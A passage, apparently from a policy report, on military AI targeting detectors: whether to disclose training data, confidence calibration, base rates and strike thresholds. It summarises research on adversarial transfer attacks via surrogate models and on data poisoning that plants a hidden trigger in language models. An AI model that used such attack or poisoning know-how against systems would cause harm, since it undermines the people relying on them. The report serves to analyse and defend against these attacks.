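The same dataset includes a test that trains networks on two simple scenes and then has them classify vehicles in three cluttered ones. Shaya ran it with ConvNeXt, a network first trained on photographs, and SARATR-X, first trained on about 180,000 radar images. ConvNeXt scored 22.8% in the new scenes and SARATR-X 16.8%. The dataset's makers had found the opposite order, with ConvNeXt at 16.5% and SARATR-X at 19.5%.

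An inspector with every image in the set could have predicted that both networks would do badly in new scenes, since the training images show so few kinds of background. But the inspector could not have told from the images which network would fail more often, because that depended on how the researchers trained them. Training choices also affected results on xView, where Lam and colleagues raised their detector's mean average precision from 0.15 to 0.26 by cutting the same satellite images into pieces of several sizes instead of one. Such differences appear only when someone tests the finished model.

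### Datasets that defence bodies have published

The oldest well-known precedent is MSTAR, a set of radar images that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory released in the late 1990s. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists ten vehicle types in the public version, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer, each imaged from all sides at one-foot resolution.

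Modern networks score about 99% on MSTAR. Because the images are public, outsiders could investigate why. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained and tested a network on what remained. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the background in MSTAR correlates with the type of vehicle, so a network can learn to recognize the background instead of the vehicle. A force that relied on the 99% figure could find the network much less accurate once the vehicles were on different ground.

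Publishing the data exposed this flaw, which researchers first reported in 2004 and 2005. Its effects continued, as MSTAR remained the field's main benchmark for another two decades. Outsiders cannot fully explain the correlation because the collection details that might account for it are not public.

The second US example is xView, an image dataset from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They assembled it for a 2018 competition to encourage new methods for national security and disaster response, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). It contains about a million labelled objects in 60 classes, across more than 1,400 square kilometres. The organisers withheld some of the images to score the entries. An armed force could likewise publish its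 training images and keep its test images secret.

Both sets differ greatly from what a targeting system would learn from in wartime. MSTAR shows a few vehicles on a single grass field. The xView images came from a commercial satellite, and the dataset's makers searched open databases to find mines, ports and airfields to include. None of xView's seven broad categories is a type of weapon. An operational set would show places the force was secretly watching, through sensors whose quality it might want to hide, with labels that reflect what its analysts knew. The two releases therefore show that defence bodies can publish useful data, but they provide little evidence about the risk of publishing operational data.

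Published data also benefits rivals. *SAR-GTR* (2025) reports that China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR, the civilian-vehicle dataset that Shaya used, and that it is ten times the size of MSTAR. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) presents the dataset as a replacement for MSTAR and attributes the shortage of such data to high costs, privacy concerns and the need for expert annotators. One of the dataset's official test settings also includes the MSTAR vehicles. A Chinese military university has thus used American data, and Shaya, at an American university, has used the Chinese dataset to expose a weakness that affects both.

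### Levels of disclosure

Between secrecy and publication there are several intermediate levels, and each lets someone outside the programme check more than the one before.

The most limited disclosure a force can make is a written summary of the training data. For the launcher detector, the force might state that the images date from 2019 to 2024 and show desert and steppe. A journalist who learned that the force was using the detector in a snowy province could then ask why, but nobody outside the force could check whether the summary was true.

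Statistics would add the number of images by vehicle type, terrain, season and angle, which is enough to predict that the detector may mislabel timber lorries seen from steep angles. Outsiders still could not check the numbers against the images, but they could look for contradictions, such as a set said to cover all seasons but collected entirely between June and August. Small numbers can reveal secrets. An enemy who read "new missile type, 12 images, April" would learn that somebody had seen the missile. Census offices have a similar problem with very small groups, and often merge them or round the figures.

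A cleared auditor can look at the images and labels. If the auditor checks 300 labels at random and finds 15 wrong, the error rate for the whole set is probably between 2.5% and 7.5%. The auditor can also search for test images that duplicate training images and ask for the legal basis for using any personal data. The public has to trust the auditor's findings. Access may be hard to arrange because, as CIGI notes, military data is often scattered among services, allies and contractors, some of whom cannot or will not hand it over.

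An ally can check the data against its own experience; a Nordic ally, for example, might notice immediately that a training set had almost no vehicles in snow. Allies already share some data for military AI. In December 2023 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced they would use common algorithms to process data from each other's sonobuoys, floating sensors that detect submarines. Inspecting the full training set behind a partner's model would be a larger step. Countries commonly share intelligence on condition that the recipient does not pass it on, so a force might need permission from several countries before showing an ally its training data. An ally that depends on a force for intelligence may also prefer not to criticise that force.

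A cryptographic commitment lets a force keep its data secret now and prove later what the data contained. The force computes a fingerprint of each image and its label with a hash function, like the one used to protect logs. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until a single fingerprint remains, which it publishes. A million images take 20 rounds. To prove later that a particular image was in the set, the force has to reveal only that image, its label and 20 other fingerprints, which total 640 bytes.

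Suppose the detector mislabels a timber lorry and the force claims that its training data contained plenty of them. An inquiry can ask for examples and check that nobody added them after the strike. A commitment does have limits:

- It does not prove that the labels were correct.
- An inquiry that wanted to confirm that the set had no images of snow would have to see the whole set.
- The force could commit to one dataset and train its model on another. To check for this, an auditor could repeat part of the training from saved intermediate weights and see whether the result roughly matched.

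If a force published all its training data, anyone could search it for wrong labels, proxies and gaps, or train a model on it and see how the model fails. The people who discovered the flaw in MSTAR, for example, did not need the Air Force's permission. But the public still could not test the force's own detector. If the data included faces or phone records, publication would also expose the people in it to further harm, whether or not it endangered military operations.

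### What an enemy could learn from the data

The most direct security risk of disclosing training data is that it can expose how a force gathers intelligence. Images can reveal a sensor's resolution, viewing angles and observation times. The choice of places reveals what interests the force, and an intercepted message may identify the phone or informant it came from. Removing dates and coordinates offers limited protection, because a recognisable ridge or road junction can still identify the location. Images that are harmless individually may also reveal a pattern of surveillance when combined.

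An enemy could also train its own model on the published data as a stand-in for the real one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) calls this stand-in a surrogate. The attacker has full access to the surrogate, designs inputs that fool it, and hopes they also fool the real model, which the attacker has never seen or queried. Researchers call it transfer when inputs designed to fool one model also fool another.

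In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured how often attacks built on one model, the surrogate, fooled another, the target, among 60 models that detect manipulated images of faces. The models differed in network design, earlier training and the data used to train them for the task. With one surrogate at a time, attacks succeeded on average 7.2% of the time using one method and 19.5% using another. Under the second method, the success rate was 19 percentage points higher when the surrogate and the target shared their training data. This is the clearest recent measurement of how much publishing training data could help an attacker, although it comes from deepfake detection, not military systems.

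Withholding the data did not stop the attacks. Mamede and colleagues also excluded every surrogate that had the target's network design or its complete set of manipulated training images. At least one attack from the remaining pool still succeeded on 64.5% of the images the target had originally classified correctly. This is an upper bound for that pool, because an image counts as a success if any of many attempts worked, and a real attacker would not know in advance which one to choose. The exclusion rule also allowed surrogates that shared part of the target's data.

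Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, assume that a failed attack alerts the defender, so an attacker may get only one attempt. They found that a lack of shared data could significantly reduce an attack's success, but that success did not rise steadily with the amount of overlap. A force that published a tenth of its data would therefore not necessarily lose a tenth of its protection, and neither side could easily estimate the loss. This uncertainty is a benefit of secrecy because it makes an attack harder to plan, but Richards and colleagues also developed a method that lets an attacker estimate the minimum success to expect.

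Attacks also transfer between radar models. *SAIPAS* (2025), which simulated physical changes to the scene around a vehicle, reports that attacks designed on one surrogate model fooled a different target model 76.9% of the time, more often than attacks designed on the target itself. Attacks designed on other surrogates transferred less well. The rates would probably be lower for a real vehicle in mud and rain. Researchers already use public military datasets in such experiments, which defenders also learn from. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) tests its attacks on MSTAR, and researchers have used xView to study attacks on overhead detectors.

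Another danger is poisoning, in which an enemy gets altered examples into the training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 altered documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the experiment does not show that more harmful behaviour would be as easy to plant. But it suggests that the size of a very large dataset offers little protection on its own.

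Disclosing training data can make poisoning easier, but it can also help expose it. If a force announces which public websites it will collect from next month, an enemy knows where to place false material. Once the collection is complete, outsiders with access to the data may find altered examples that the developers overlooked. A force could get most of the benefit of disclosure by naming its public sources only after it has collected and secured the data.

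### Would a transparent system become predictable?

The broadest objection to disclosure is that an enemy who understands a system can predict what it will do. On this view, a military system should be predictable only to the force that uses it, and information given to the public cannot be kept from the enemy.

The security objection to disclosure is strongest for a model's weights. An enemy who has a detector's weights can run the detector on photographs of its own disguised launchers until it finds a disguise that works. An enemy with only the training data would be less sure that a disguise works, and one with only a written summary of the data would be less sure still. Security is therefore a good reason to keep the weights secret, but a weaker reason to withhold a general description of the data.

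Security is a good reason not to publish some of the facts that auditors most want to know. If the training data includes no launchers under netting, disclosing that would reveal a defect to auditors but also hint to an enemy how to hide launchers. Gaps that endanger civilians are usually safer to disclose. If the force announces that the detector may confuse timber lorries with launchers, drivers and aid agencies can take precautions, while the enemy would most likely gain the idea of using timber lorries as decoys. That is a disadvantage, but armies have long used decoys.

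A common reply is that secrecy protects poorly. Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The comparison with targeting models is imperfect, because a user can replace a stolen key in seconds and protect later messages, but attacks that fooled a detector may well still work after a force retrains it.

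The better argument for disclosure is that enemies have other ways to learn what the data would reveal. They can see which of their vehicles the force strikes and which it misses, capture a drone, or recruit an employee of the contractor. They also have better pictures of their own launchers than the force does. But they may not know which disguises the force has photographed, so keeping that secret could be valuable for a time.

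Hardening a model, which means training it on deceptive inputs with the correct labels, can protect it in a way that does not depend on secrecy. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested a transfer attack called GHOST. Using the type of surrogate that worked better against each network, GHOST fooled an ordinary network 49% of the time and a hardened one 8%. The two networks also had different designs, so hardening may not explain the whole difference. Hardening can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. A force that could accept that loss would be better protected by a hardened model and secret data together than by either alone, but a model that is safe only while its data stays secret is a poor choice for a long war.

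### Who decides what "where security allows" means

Without a procedure, the holder of the data decides what "where security allows" means. The programme office usually knows the data best, but disclosure could embarrass it by revealing wrong labels or unlawful collection. A contractor may cite security when its real concern is a competitor. Officials also have an incentive to withhold too much, since a leak can end their careers and needless secrecy almost never does.

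Parts of existing law could inform a better procedure. CIGI reads the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as allowing exceptions for security and defence only case by case, where they are necessary and proportionate. The regulation does not cover national security activities that fall outside EU law, so it is useful more as a model than as a rule that already binds armies. In the United States, President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 allowed officials to classify information only if they could identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. It also prohibited classifying information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, and required officials to set a date or event for declassification.

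A workable test for training data could combine these elements:

1. The force divides the dataset into parts, such as satellite images, drone video and personal records, and makes a separate decision for each.
2. For every part it wants to withhold, it states in writing what an enemy would gain that it does not already have. Embarrassment and commercial advantage do not count as security reasons.
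3. If it cannot publish a part, it chooses the next most open level that avoids the stated harm.
4. Each restriction expires after a fixed period, perhaps two years for statistics and ten for images, unless the force renews it with fresh reasons.
5. A cleared reviewer outside the programme can see everything, reject the reasons and order more disclosure. The force can appeal, but not to the programme office.

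The hardest question to settle is who should bear the burden of proof. Defence officials can reasonably argue that it should fall on those who want disclosure, because nobody can take back published data, whereas a force can always publish later what it withheld by mistake. This argument is strong for publication but much weaker for access by cleared auditors, who work in secure rooms and can lose their clearance. The burden could therefore vary with the level of disclosure. A force would need to show only a specific and plausible harm to refuse publication, but to refuse a cleared auditor it would have to show that access itself was dangerous and that no safer arrangement existed.

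Applied to the launcher detector, the test might produce these results:

| Part of the data | What an enemy could gain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial satellite images of vehicles on the force's own training grounds | Very little | Publish |
| Commercial satellite images of haulage yards in the province | Knowledge of which yards the force watches | Publish merged statistics now; review the images after two years |
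| Video from a secret drone camera | The camera's quality and flight pattern | Cleared auditors only, with a public commitment |
| List of disguises missing from the data | A guide to hiding launchers | Cleared auditors, and allies that use the detector |
| Phone records of local residents | Identities of sources and private people | Never publish; auditors check the legal basis and use |

Reviewing every image would be impractical in a large set that grows daily. The force could instead set rules for whole categories of images and ask the reviewer to check a random sample of decisions. The reviewer would also have to consider whether several releases that were harmless separately would be revealing together. During a fast campaign, even this might delay publication too long, but the force could quickly prepare a summary and a commitment and publish them before the system enters service.

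### Models whose makers do not disclose their data

Armed forces do not know what the training data of many commercial models contains, so they could not disclose it even if security allowed. Suppliers may withhold this information to protect trade secrets or avoid copyright claims. Major AI companies scored an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

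A detector can have this problem too. Developers often start, as Shaya did, with a network that someone else trained on general images, and then fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own examples. If the contractor's datasheet covers only the launcher images, it leaves out the earlier training data. The datasheet should at least name the original network and list what its maker has disclosed, so that an auditor can see where the record stops.

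A language model's original training data may run to trillions of words, far too many for anyone to read. A cleared auditor could still learn a good deal by using a search tool on the supplier's premises. The auditor could check whether the test questions appeared in the training data, in which case a high score could reflect memory. Other searches could show how much of the text was in the dialect spoken in the province, or whether the data included known enemy propaganda.

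Armed forces have the most influence over suppliers before they sign a contract. CIGI recommends including data governance in supplier agreements and preventing data from being locked in with one company. A ministry could require suppliers to disclose fine-tuning data to cleared auditors, answer standard questions about the original training data and report any later discovery of poisoned or unlawful material. A small armed force may have too little buying power to insist on all of this, but several allies could ask for the same terms together.

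If a supplier still refuses, the force has to rely more on tests. For a language model, the force can count the omissions in its summaries of newly written intelligence reports, which the model cannot have seen in training. These tests may still miss a hidden trigger completely. A cautious force could therefore let the model find and summarise reports, with links to the originals for analysts, but not let it suggest targets. That restriction would slow the work somewhat, and a supplier that wanted it lifted would have a reason to open its data to an auditor.

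## What a confidence score means and when it fails

A force that has tested a detector and inspected its training data still has to tell the operator how far to trust each detection. The operator's screen usually shows a confidence score, such as "launcher, 0.87". This means an 87% chance that the vehicle is a launcher only if someone has compared the detector's scores with the true answers, in conditions like those of the mission, and corrected any mismatch. Otherwise, the operator can easily mistake the score for a probability.

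### From raw outputs to a score

For each vehicle, the last layer of the launcher detector produces one number per class. These numbers, called logits, can be of any size. Suppose the timber lorry gets 3.0 for "launcher" and 1.1 for "lorry". The software converts them with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

*score(launcher) = e³·⁰ / (e³·⁰ + e¹·¹) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 3.0) = 0.87*

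Softmax scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, like probabilities, but the formula does not make them match how often the network is right, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) points out. In its example, a network that judged whether an image contained a vehicle gave scores too close to 0 and 1.

Training helps to explain this. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. The penalty is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 0.01 for a score of 0.99. Even when the network already labels every training image correctly, larger logits reduce the penalty further, so training can push the scores towards 1 without making the network more accurate on new images. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) gives this as part of the reason neural networks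 have been more overconfident than older methods.

The scores for the listed classes must also add up to 1. If the only classes are "launcher" and "lorry" and the image shows a combine harvester, the detector has to divide the total between two wrong answers, and one of them may well get 0.95. Many detectors have an extra class for background, but that helps only if the training images contained something like a harvester.

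### Measuring calibration

A detector is calibrated if, for every score *p*, the outputs with that score are right in a share *p* of cases:

*P(correct | score = p) = p*

Testers rarely have enough detections with a score of exactly 0.87 to check this directly. They therefore sort detections into ranges of scores, called bins, and compare the average score in each bin with the share that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

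*ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − score_b|*

Here *n_b* is the number of detections in bin *b*, and *N* is the total. The table gives a worked example using an invented test of 1,000 "launcher" detections.

| Scores in bin | Detections | Average score | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
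| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | ECE = 0.12 |

The rows are more useful to an operator than the total because they show that this detector is most overconfident in the top bin, where people are most likely to act on its output. Of the 500 detections in that bin, 100 are wrong, whereas the scores imply about 20.

A detector can have a low ECE and still be useless. If 1% of the vehicles in a province are launchers, software that gave every vehicle a launcher score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish launchers from other vehicles. Gaps between score and accuracy can also cancel out. Suppose detections scored 0.8 are right 90% of the time on sand and 60% of the time in snow, and two thirds of them are on sand. Together they are right 80% of the time, so the measured gap is zero even though the score is too low on sand and too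 high in snow.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest common correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number *T*, the temperature. Developers proceed as follows:

1. They set aside labelled images that the network did not train on.
2. They run the network on these images and save the logits.
3. They search for the value of *T* that gives the correct labels the highest overall likelihood after softmax.
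4. They fix *T*, and in use the software divides every logit by it before computing the score.

If *T* is 2, the timber lorry's logits become 1.5 and 0.55, and its launcher score falls from 0.87 to 0.72. The label stays the same because dividing both logits by 2 leaves the larger one larger. Temperature scaling therefore does not affect accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, but it may still change what the operator sees. With the display threshold at 0.80, the timber lorry would disappear from the screen, and so would any real launcher with the same logits. A force that recalibrates a detector therefore also has to review its thresholds.

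*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularized temperature scaling. It found that networks of the time had become more accurate but worse calibrated, and that this simple method was often the most effective remedy. The common belief that neural networks are overconfident comes largely from that period and no longer holds for every network. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer image networks were underconfident on familiar kinds of image. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. Temperature scaling cut the ECE to 0.016.

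Temperature scaling does not guarantee reliable confidence scores on new images. It adjusts the scores using the single value that works best on images the developers set aside, and relies on later images resembling them. Hekler and colleagues tested it on images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. At the two most severe levels, temperature scaling increased the calibration error of one newer network, EVA, by 0.018 and 0.034. The likely reason is that EVA's original scores were too low, which partly offset its loss of accuracy on corrupted images, and temperature scaling removed this offset by raising the scores.

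They also found that results from web photographs did not carry over reliably to medical images. A force should expect the same problem with radar and satellite images, and should measure calibration on its own data. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that two established correction methods did little to improve calibration or made it worse on the public MSTAR radar images of military vehicles.

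### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a list of possible labels instead of a corrected score, and the list is built to include the right label at a rate the developers set in advance. Suppose they want a rate of at least 90% and have 99 labelled images that the network did not train on.

1. For each image, they subtract the score of the correct label from 1. A large result means that the network gave the right answer a low score.
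2. They sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Say it is 0.70.
3. For each new image, the software lists every label with a score of at least 1 − 0.70, or 0.30.

A vehicle that scores 0.62 for "launcher" and 0.38 for "lorry" gets both labels, so the analyst knows that the detector cannot separate them. The timber lorry scores 0.87 for "launcher" and 0.13 for "lorry", so it gets only the "launcher" label, which is one of the errors that the method permits.

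The method is attractive largely because its guarantee holds however badly calibrated the network is. Penso explains that the main condition is that the images are independent draws from the same source. That condition fails if the 99 images show sand and the new ones show snow. The developers also need correct labels, and Penso's findings suggest that wrong labels harm calibration even more than they harm training.

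Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all vehicles. In a province where 1% of vehicles are launchers and the rest are lorries, software that always listed only "lorry" would include the right label 99% of the time and miss every launcher. Developers can prevent this by computing a separate cut-off for each class, if they have enough labelled launchers. They still cannot promise that 90% of the vehicles listed only as "launcher" are launchers, because that share depends on how many lorries there are to mistake for launchers.

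### The same detector in two theatres

A hypothetical detector finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of lorries. The table shows how the value of an alarm changes with the number of launchers in a region with 100,000 vehicles.

| Launchers | Launchers flagged | Lorries flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | about 1,000 | 4% |
| 500 | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |

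The detector is equally good at telling launchers from lorries in every row. With 50 launchers, though, there are almost 2,000 lorries for each one, and 1% of the lorries far outnumber 90% of the launchers. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If *b* is the base rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

*0.90b / (0.90b + 0.01(1 − b))*

Suppose the developers calibrated the detector where there were 5,000 launchers, and the screen correctly shows a confidence of 0.83 for each alarm. The force then moves the detector to a theatre with 50 launchers. The vehicles look the same, so the screen still shows 0.83, but only about one alarm in 23 comes from a launcher.

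If the force knows the new base rate, it can correct the scores. Developers convert a score to odds, multiply by the ratio of the new odds of meeting a launcher to the old odds, and convert back. A calibrated score of 0.99 from the first theatre becomes about 0.48 in the second. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because it only rescales the logits. Platt scaling, a related method that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, can also shift them.

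The force often doesn't know the new base rate, because the enemy hides its launchers. If intelligence staff can only narrow the number of launchers to between 50 and 500, the probability that an alarm marks a real launcher is between 4% and 31%.

Such alarms can still be useful if a second sensor checks them. If that sensor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm about 40 of the 45 launchers and only about ten of the 1,000 lorries. About 80% of the vehicles that both sensors flag are then launchers. The calculation fails if both sensors mistake timber lorries for launchers, because their mistakes would no longer be independent.

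### When the images change

Unlike a change in base rate, which doesn't affect how the vehicles look, other kinds of distribution shift change the images themselves. The detector's error rates then change too, so nobody can correct the scores by arithmetic alone.

The best-known military example is a 2021 US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports the account of Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence implied 90%. Anyone who trusted that figure would have expected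 one detection in ten to be wrong, when in fact about three in four were.

Simpson was speaking from memory about an experimental program, and he gave no sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the failure. The angle alone could have caused much of it, given how far accuracy fell in Shaya's later radar experiments when a viewing angle was missing from the training data.

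Bad weather can produce the same mismatch. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), a study of software that classifies the ground in satellite images, compared scores with accuracy separately for clear and cloudy areas. Some of the models were consistently overconfident under cloud, where their scores fell less than their accuracy did.

#### Published figures for Maven

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to those figures, which Katie Livingstone repeated in a 2026 Air Force Times article, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

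More recent accounts describe failures in other places, though mostly from earlier periods. Katrina Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy fell to 30% or lower when the military took algorithms that had worked in the desert and used them in the Philippines, where the background was largely green. In Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The software could not recognise tanks or tell intact ones from those with their turrets blown off, which made it useless for assessing damage. Scores started to recover once the training data included satellite images of Ukraine. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, says that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early use in Somalia. During one raid, however, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

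Claims about current performance include few numbers. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the US agency that runs Maven's image analysis, claims "high accuracy". Manson says that an effort begun in 2023 to detect Chinese ships has produced an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with one camera, a drop of spray can disrupt tracking.

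In *Sensing the Threat* (2026), Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, disagrees with the sceptics and argues that computer vision is mature and that institutions are slow to adopt it. Her claim is strongest for the two uses she emphasises, spotting changes across a wide area and following objects over time, where a person can check what the software finds. She is more cautious about targeting. An analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, but a targeteer may have to tell a T-72 from a T-90, and models trained on fixed datasets can quickly become obsolete as enemies modify their equipment.

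None of the Maven figures shows whether the system is calibrated. A detector that is right only 30% of the time in fog still gives its operator sound information if it displays scores of about 0.3 in those conditions. To judge Maven's calibration, an outsider would need the scores that accompanied the wrong detections and a definition of "accuracy", since the published 60% could mean the share of objects found or the share of labels that were right. The comparison with human analysts also needs care, because Manson reports that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly for lack of a baseline for human performance.

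### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate check can estimate whether an image resembles the training data. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) explain why one score is not enough. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the image, such as a blurred vehicle that could be a launcher or a lorry, and more training images of the same quality would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model meets something unfamiliar, such as a vehicle in a new camouflage pattern, and more training images would help. Softmax gives an ambiguous vehicle a middling score but may give an unfamiliar one any score, including a very high one.

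In the paper's invented example, an analyst uses a neural network to identify enemy vehicles. The enemy introduces a new camouflage pattern, and the software marks a camouflaged vehicle as unlike anything in the network's training data, which warns the analyst not to rely on the label. An explanation of the label would not have given that warning, and might have been meaningless for an image so unlike the training data.

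Developers can build such a check by measuring how far the values an image produces inside the network are from those produced by the training images. They can also train several networks from different starting weights and see whether their outputs differ, a method called a deep ensemble. Like the detector, these checks are imperfect because they learn from a limited set of images. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which deep ensembles and other popular methods for estimating uncertainty became markedly less well calibrated under distribution shift.

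Some checks need no neural network. Every satellite image comes with a record of the sensor, viewing angle, place and date, which software can compare with a list of the conditions in which testers measured the detector's performance. In the Air Force test, a rule that the sensor and viewing angle must be on the list would have stopped the 90% figure from reaching anyone. Such a rule would not detect new camouflage, so it makes sense to use both kinds of check.

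### Deliberate deception

Calibration describes how often a score has been right in the past, and an enemy can change how often it is right in the future. Suppose the enemy adds 2,000 decoys to the theatre with 5,000 launchers, and the detector flags 90% of them. That adds 1,800 false alarms and lowers the share of alarms that are real from 83% to 62%, but the screen still shows 0.83. A check for unfamiliar inputs helps little, because a good decoy looks like the launchers in the training data.

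Hiding real launchers produces the opposite error. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. A low score for "launcher" is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle is harmless.

Deception also breaks the conformal guarantee, because the enemy's vehicles no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Developers can include known decoys and camouflage in the calibration set, but this restores the guarantee only for those tricks, and only while the enemy uses them about as often as they appear in the set. For a new trick, the force has to rely on a different kind of evidence, such as a heat signature that an inflatable launcher lacks.

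### Language models

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, which can differ greatly from the chance that the resulting statement is true. If a model could equally well write "launcher", "missile vehicle" or "rocket truck", each phrase gets a modest probability even when the model would identify the same object every time.

When the answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice exam, the two kinds of probability are the same, and testers can measure calibration in the usual way. OpenAI did this in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On one set of exam questions, the model's ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after the later training that makes a model follow instructions, which means its probabilities became less reliable.

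Users can instead ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that these percentages were often better calibrated than word probabilities in models trained to follow instructions, but Xiong and colleagues found that models tended to be overconfident, with most of their stated percentages between 80% and 100%. Another method, published by researchers at Oxford in 2024, is to ask the model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and measure how much they vary. This detects many invented answers but misses errors that the model makes consistently. For instance, if every retrieved report repeats an outdated claim about the haulage yard, the model will probably give the same wrong answer each time.

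Suppliers have since replaced all the models in these experiments, so the results are better evidence about methods than about the error rates of today's models. Most of the experiments also used short questions with known answers. A force that wants a figure for its own model would have to collect several hundred intelligence questions whose answers later became clear, confirm that the model had not seen those answers in training, and compare the model's stated confidence with how often it was right.

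Combining a detector with a language model can also lose the detector's confidence score. CSIS describes a Palantir demonstration in which software loaded detections from drone sensors into the Maven Smart System and passed them to a language-model agent, which produced insights and recommended next steps. If such an agent writes "there is a launcher at the yard", the sentence omits the detector's score of 0.87. The software could attach the original score and the conditions under which it was tested to every statement that depends on a detection. Some outputs, however, have no such score. For example, Air Force Times reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance within Maven, and no later observation can establish that a target ranked third was the third most important.

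### Choosing the score at which to act

A calibrated score still leaves open how high it must be before anyone acts. In decision theory, the answer depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that the vehicle is a launcher, *F* the harm of striking a lorry and *M* the harm of letting a launcher go. Striking carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*, and holding fire carries *pM*. Striking is therefore the less harmful choice when:

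*p > F / (F + M)*

The threshold for a strike is 0.9 if striking a lorry is nine times as bad as letting a launcher go, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad. The threshold for sending a drone to take a closer look is much lower, because a false alarm only wastes a flight. If missing a launcher is 49 times as bad as a wasted flight, the threshold is 0.02. The 4% alarms from the theatre with 50 launchers would then justify a look, but they are far below either strike threshold. Browne and Bailey make the same distinction when they ask whether a 5% error rate is tolerable in a system that controls a lethal weapon or in one that only gives recommendations.

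Testing the detector cannot determine *F* and *M*. Someone has to weigh the death of a lorry driver against the deaths that a missile might cause, and people disagree about this for serious reasons. Some count expected deaths on each side and accept a fairly low threshold when the missile threatens a city. Others hold that killing a civilian is worse than failing to prevent the enemy from killing someone, which raises both *F* and the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, a force that strikes 1,000 vehicles scored at exactly 0.9 should expect to hit 100 lorries.

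The formula also leaves out legal limits. The danger launchers pose does not make a lorry driver a lawful target, and the legal presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt applies however harmful it would be to miss a launcher. A high score does not settle whether a strike is proportionate, since even a launcher identified with certainty may be parked beside a clinic. The formula is therefore better suited to rejecting thresholds that are too low than to authorising strikes.

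Developers can make this choice without noticing it. A contractor that delivers a detector with the display threshold at 0.5, a common default, has in effect treated the two errors as equally bad when deciding what the operator sees. Commanders and their lawyers should set the threshold for each use, record their reasons and review it whenever the theatre or the model changes. Otherwise, a shortage of targets can determine the threshold, as reportedly happened with Lavender.

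### Whether an honest number exists in new conditions

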